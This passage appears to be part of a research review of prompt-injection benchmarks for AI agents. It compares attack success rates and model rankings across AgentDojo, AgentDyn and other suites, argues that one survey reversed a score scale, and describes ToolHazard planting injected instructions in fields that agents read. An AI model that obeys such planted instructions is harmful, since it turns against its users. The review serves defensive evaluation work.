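The mix of requests can't explain every difference between AgentDojo and AgentDyn results. Open-ended actions make up 6% of the AgentDojo cases in this study and 20% of the AgentDyn cases. Applying AgentDyn's mix to PIGuard's AgentDojo results would raise the success rate of adaptive attacks from 28.0% to about 32%, but the measured rate on AgentDyn was 14.8%. Perhaps the defended agent got too little done on AgentDyn to reach the attacker's goal.

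### The order of models across workplaces

A buyer choosing between models may need only their order, and that could stay the same even if the harm rates change. In their survey of safety benchmarks, Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on 50 injection cases from each AgentDojo workplace. The models' order was similar in Banking, Slack, Travel and the original Workspace, with rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) from 0.76 to 0.92. Ignoring ties, two workplaces with a correlation of 0.76 agree on which of two models is safer in 88% of comparisons:

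$$\text{share of pairs in the same order}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.92, the two rankings agree on the order of 96% of model pairs. The correlation was only about 0.38 for Workspace Plus, but just five models completed it. The survey reports significance levels below 0.013 for the other four workplaces. These look weak for such high correlations across 12 models, so some comparisons may have included only seven or eight models.

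Attack success rates differ far more between these workplaces than model rankings do. For example, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on GitHub tasks did far better in Slack than in Workspace against the same model. A new domain therefore seems to change the level of risk more than the model rankings, at least when the attack, scoring and surrounding software stay the same.

The order may not hold even then. The same attacker succeeded more often against GPT-6 Luna than against GPT-5.6 Terra on GitHub tasks, and less often on Shopping tasks. The comparison is uneven because the attacker had practised against Terra and not Luna, but it shows that the ranking of two closely matched models can reverse between environments.

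### A probable reversed scale

In the survey's most striking result, Li, Fung and colleagues found almost no agreement between the model rankings on AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm (harmful requests from users) and ODCV-Bench (pressure to break rules to meet targets). They concluded that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory judgements of safety. However, the AgentDojo scores behind this conclusion look wrong. The table gives each model's rate of unsafe behaviour, with an extra column showing the AgentDojo rates with the scale reversed.

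| Model | AgentDojo, as published | AgentDojo, if reversed | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 8% | 42% | Not completed | 16% |
| Grok 4.20 | 40% | 60% | 2% | 74% | 67% |

A 100% rate would mean that attacks succeeded in essentially all 250 cases, including those with long and difficult goals. Even GPT-4o's rate in 2024, when models were much easier to attack, was below 50%. Ma and colleagues measured a 0.3% attack success rate on AgentDojo for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than Opus 4.6. On AgentDyn, the same standard attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 5.0% of cases.

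Li, Fung and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. Invariant Labs, which helped build AgentDojo, describes that score as "whether an attacker can achieve their goal". If the score is 1 when the attacker succeeds, their calculation gives the share of attacks that failed.

The survey defends the 100% rates by arguing that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including injected ones, and cites the consistent order across workplaces as confirmation. That consistency can't settle the question. Reversing the scale in every workplace reverses every ranking, so the correlations between them stay exactly the same:

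$$\tau(1-x,\,1-y)=\tau(x,y).$$

The finding about the four workplaces therefore survives the error, if there is one. The comparison between benchmarks doesn't, because only one of the four columns would be reversed. The survey measures that agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For $m$ benchmarks and $n$ models without ties,

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

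where $S$ measures how far the models' total ranks spread around their average. Four unrelated rankings give a $W$ of 0.25 on average. The survey's 0.10 is lower than most random rankings would produce, as one might expect if a column were upside down. With the survey's rounded scores for the 11 models that completed everything, $W$ comes to about 0.15 as published and about 0.45 with the AgentDojo column reversed.

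Much of that rise comes from Grok 4.20, which would go from the safest of those 11 models on AgentDojo to the least safe on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the agreement would be hard to distinguish from chance. InjecAgent contributes almost nothing, because the other ten models all scored zero on it.

The evidence strongly suggests a reversal but doesn't prove it. If the scores are reversed, Llama 4 Maverick has an attack success rate of 8% on AgentDojo but 42% on InjecAgent. That fits awkwardly, though a weak agent could plausibly obey a one-step attack and fail at a longer one. Scores published elsewhere don't settle the matter, since Stanford's AIMS Lab has AgentDojo results only for older models, none of them among the survey's 12. The name Workspace Plus matches the version in Inspect Evals, which suggests that the survey's scores came from there. Checking what score a successful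 attack received in a single log from the survey's runs would answer the question.

Even with correct scores, the four benchmarks would say little about new environments, because they also test different kinds of harm.

### Training in generated environments

If results depend on the environment, developers could try training agents in many environments. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates building them. A language model reads existing tool-use tasks, infers what system each would belong to, and describes that system's data, rules and operations. It then turns the description into a working program. One agent tries the tools while another checks the results, and the pipeline discards environments that fail too often.

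ToolHazard next looks for text fields that an outsider could write to and that the agent will read during its task. An attacking model plants an instruction there, and generated code checks whether the final state meets the user's goal and whether it meets the attacker's. One environment costs about $0.59 to generate, not counting its tasks and attacks. The first pass produced 191 environments. Of these, 60 were used for training and 28 make up a test suite with 87 tasks.

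Judging by their names, the environments seem less varied than their number suggests. About two-thirds of the test environments concern health or fitness, such as hospital billing, sleep tracking and pregnancy tracking. An online product review system appears in both the training and test lists, although Mou and colleagues describe the two sets as disjoint.

They trained two small models in these environments. During reinforcement learning, a run's reward was

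$$R=R_{\text{task}}-R_{\text{injected}},$$

so an agent gained by finishing the user's job and lost by obeying the attacker. Refusing to act earned nothing. A comparison model had similar training without attacks. AgentDojo was the outside test, with environments that people had built by hand.

| Model and training | Attack success, ToolHazard's test suite | Attack success, AgentDojo | User tasks completed, AgentDojo |
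|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.1% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, clean environments | 32.4% | 13.1% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, attacked environments | 22.8% | 7.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 36.1% | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean environments | 19.3% | 27.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, attacked environments | 18.1% | 18.3% | 52.1% |

Training without attacks barely changed the attack success rate on AgentDojo. Training with attacks nearly halved the rate for the smaller model and cut it by about a third for the larger one, without making either model less useful. This is good evidence that resistance learned in generated environments can carry over to handmade ones.

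The evidence is stronger for the smaller model, whose percentages fit AgentDojo's full 949 cases. The larger model has eight unrounded AgentDojo figures, including its result with ordinary supervised training alone. Seven of them fit a total of 144 cases, the size of the Banking workplace, so the larger model's test may have covered only that workplace. With 144 cases, chance could explain a fall from 27.1% to 18.3%.

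The attack may also have been more familiar to the model than the environment was, because one of the six attack styles in the training data has the same template as AgentDojo's standard attack. Mou and colleagues tested new styles separately on their own test suite, by training Qwen3-8B on three styles and attacking it with the other three. The attack success rate was 37.2% before training, 28.8% after training without attacks and 26.9% after training with them, so including attacks lowered the rate by less than two more percentage points. Examples of avoiding a few kinds of hazard had also helped only a little on OS-BLIND.

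### Practice on 65 websites

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's ability carries over to new websites. It contains no attacks, so it can't show whether safety carries over. The researchers built MiniWeb, a set of 65 connected websites in 15 domains, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 52 of them, holding out the other 13. The training used about 3,100 short runs, each practising one interaction, such as setting a filter or filling in a form.

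On the 13 unseen sites, the model's success at single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but its success at full tasks barely changed, from 38.7% to 39.2%. On Online-Mind2Web, its success at full tasks fell from 17.9% to 8.6%. The trained model had learned to stop after one interaction, and a full task requires several. As with the defences on AgentDyn, a change in the structure of the task reduced performance more than a change of setting.

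Adding a planner that split each task into single steps solved much of this problem. Success on the unseen sites reached 58.1% when the trained model carried out the steps, compared with 45.2% for an untrained model. Another model, trained on the same number of complete tasks from the training sites, reached only 47.8% with the same planner. The kind of practice made a difference here even though the number of training sites was the same.

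The unseen sites may have been easier than unrelated ones, because the same coding agent built all 65 sites. But the planner also did better on three outside benchmarks with the trained model than with an untrained one, so shared design probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Neither project varied the number of training environments, so neither shows whether 60 environments work better than six. Researchers could test this with little extra work by building versions of ToolHazard's training set from five, 20 or 60 environments, each with 1,040 examples of the same length and attack style. They would then compare the resulting models in each AgentDojo workplace separately, using attack styles absent from training. Including some of AgentDyn's tasks would show whether any benefit of variety remains when the agent also has to change its plan.
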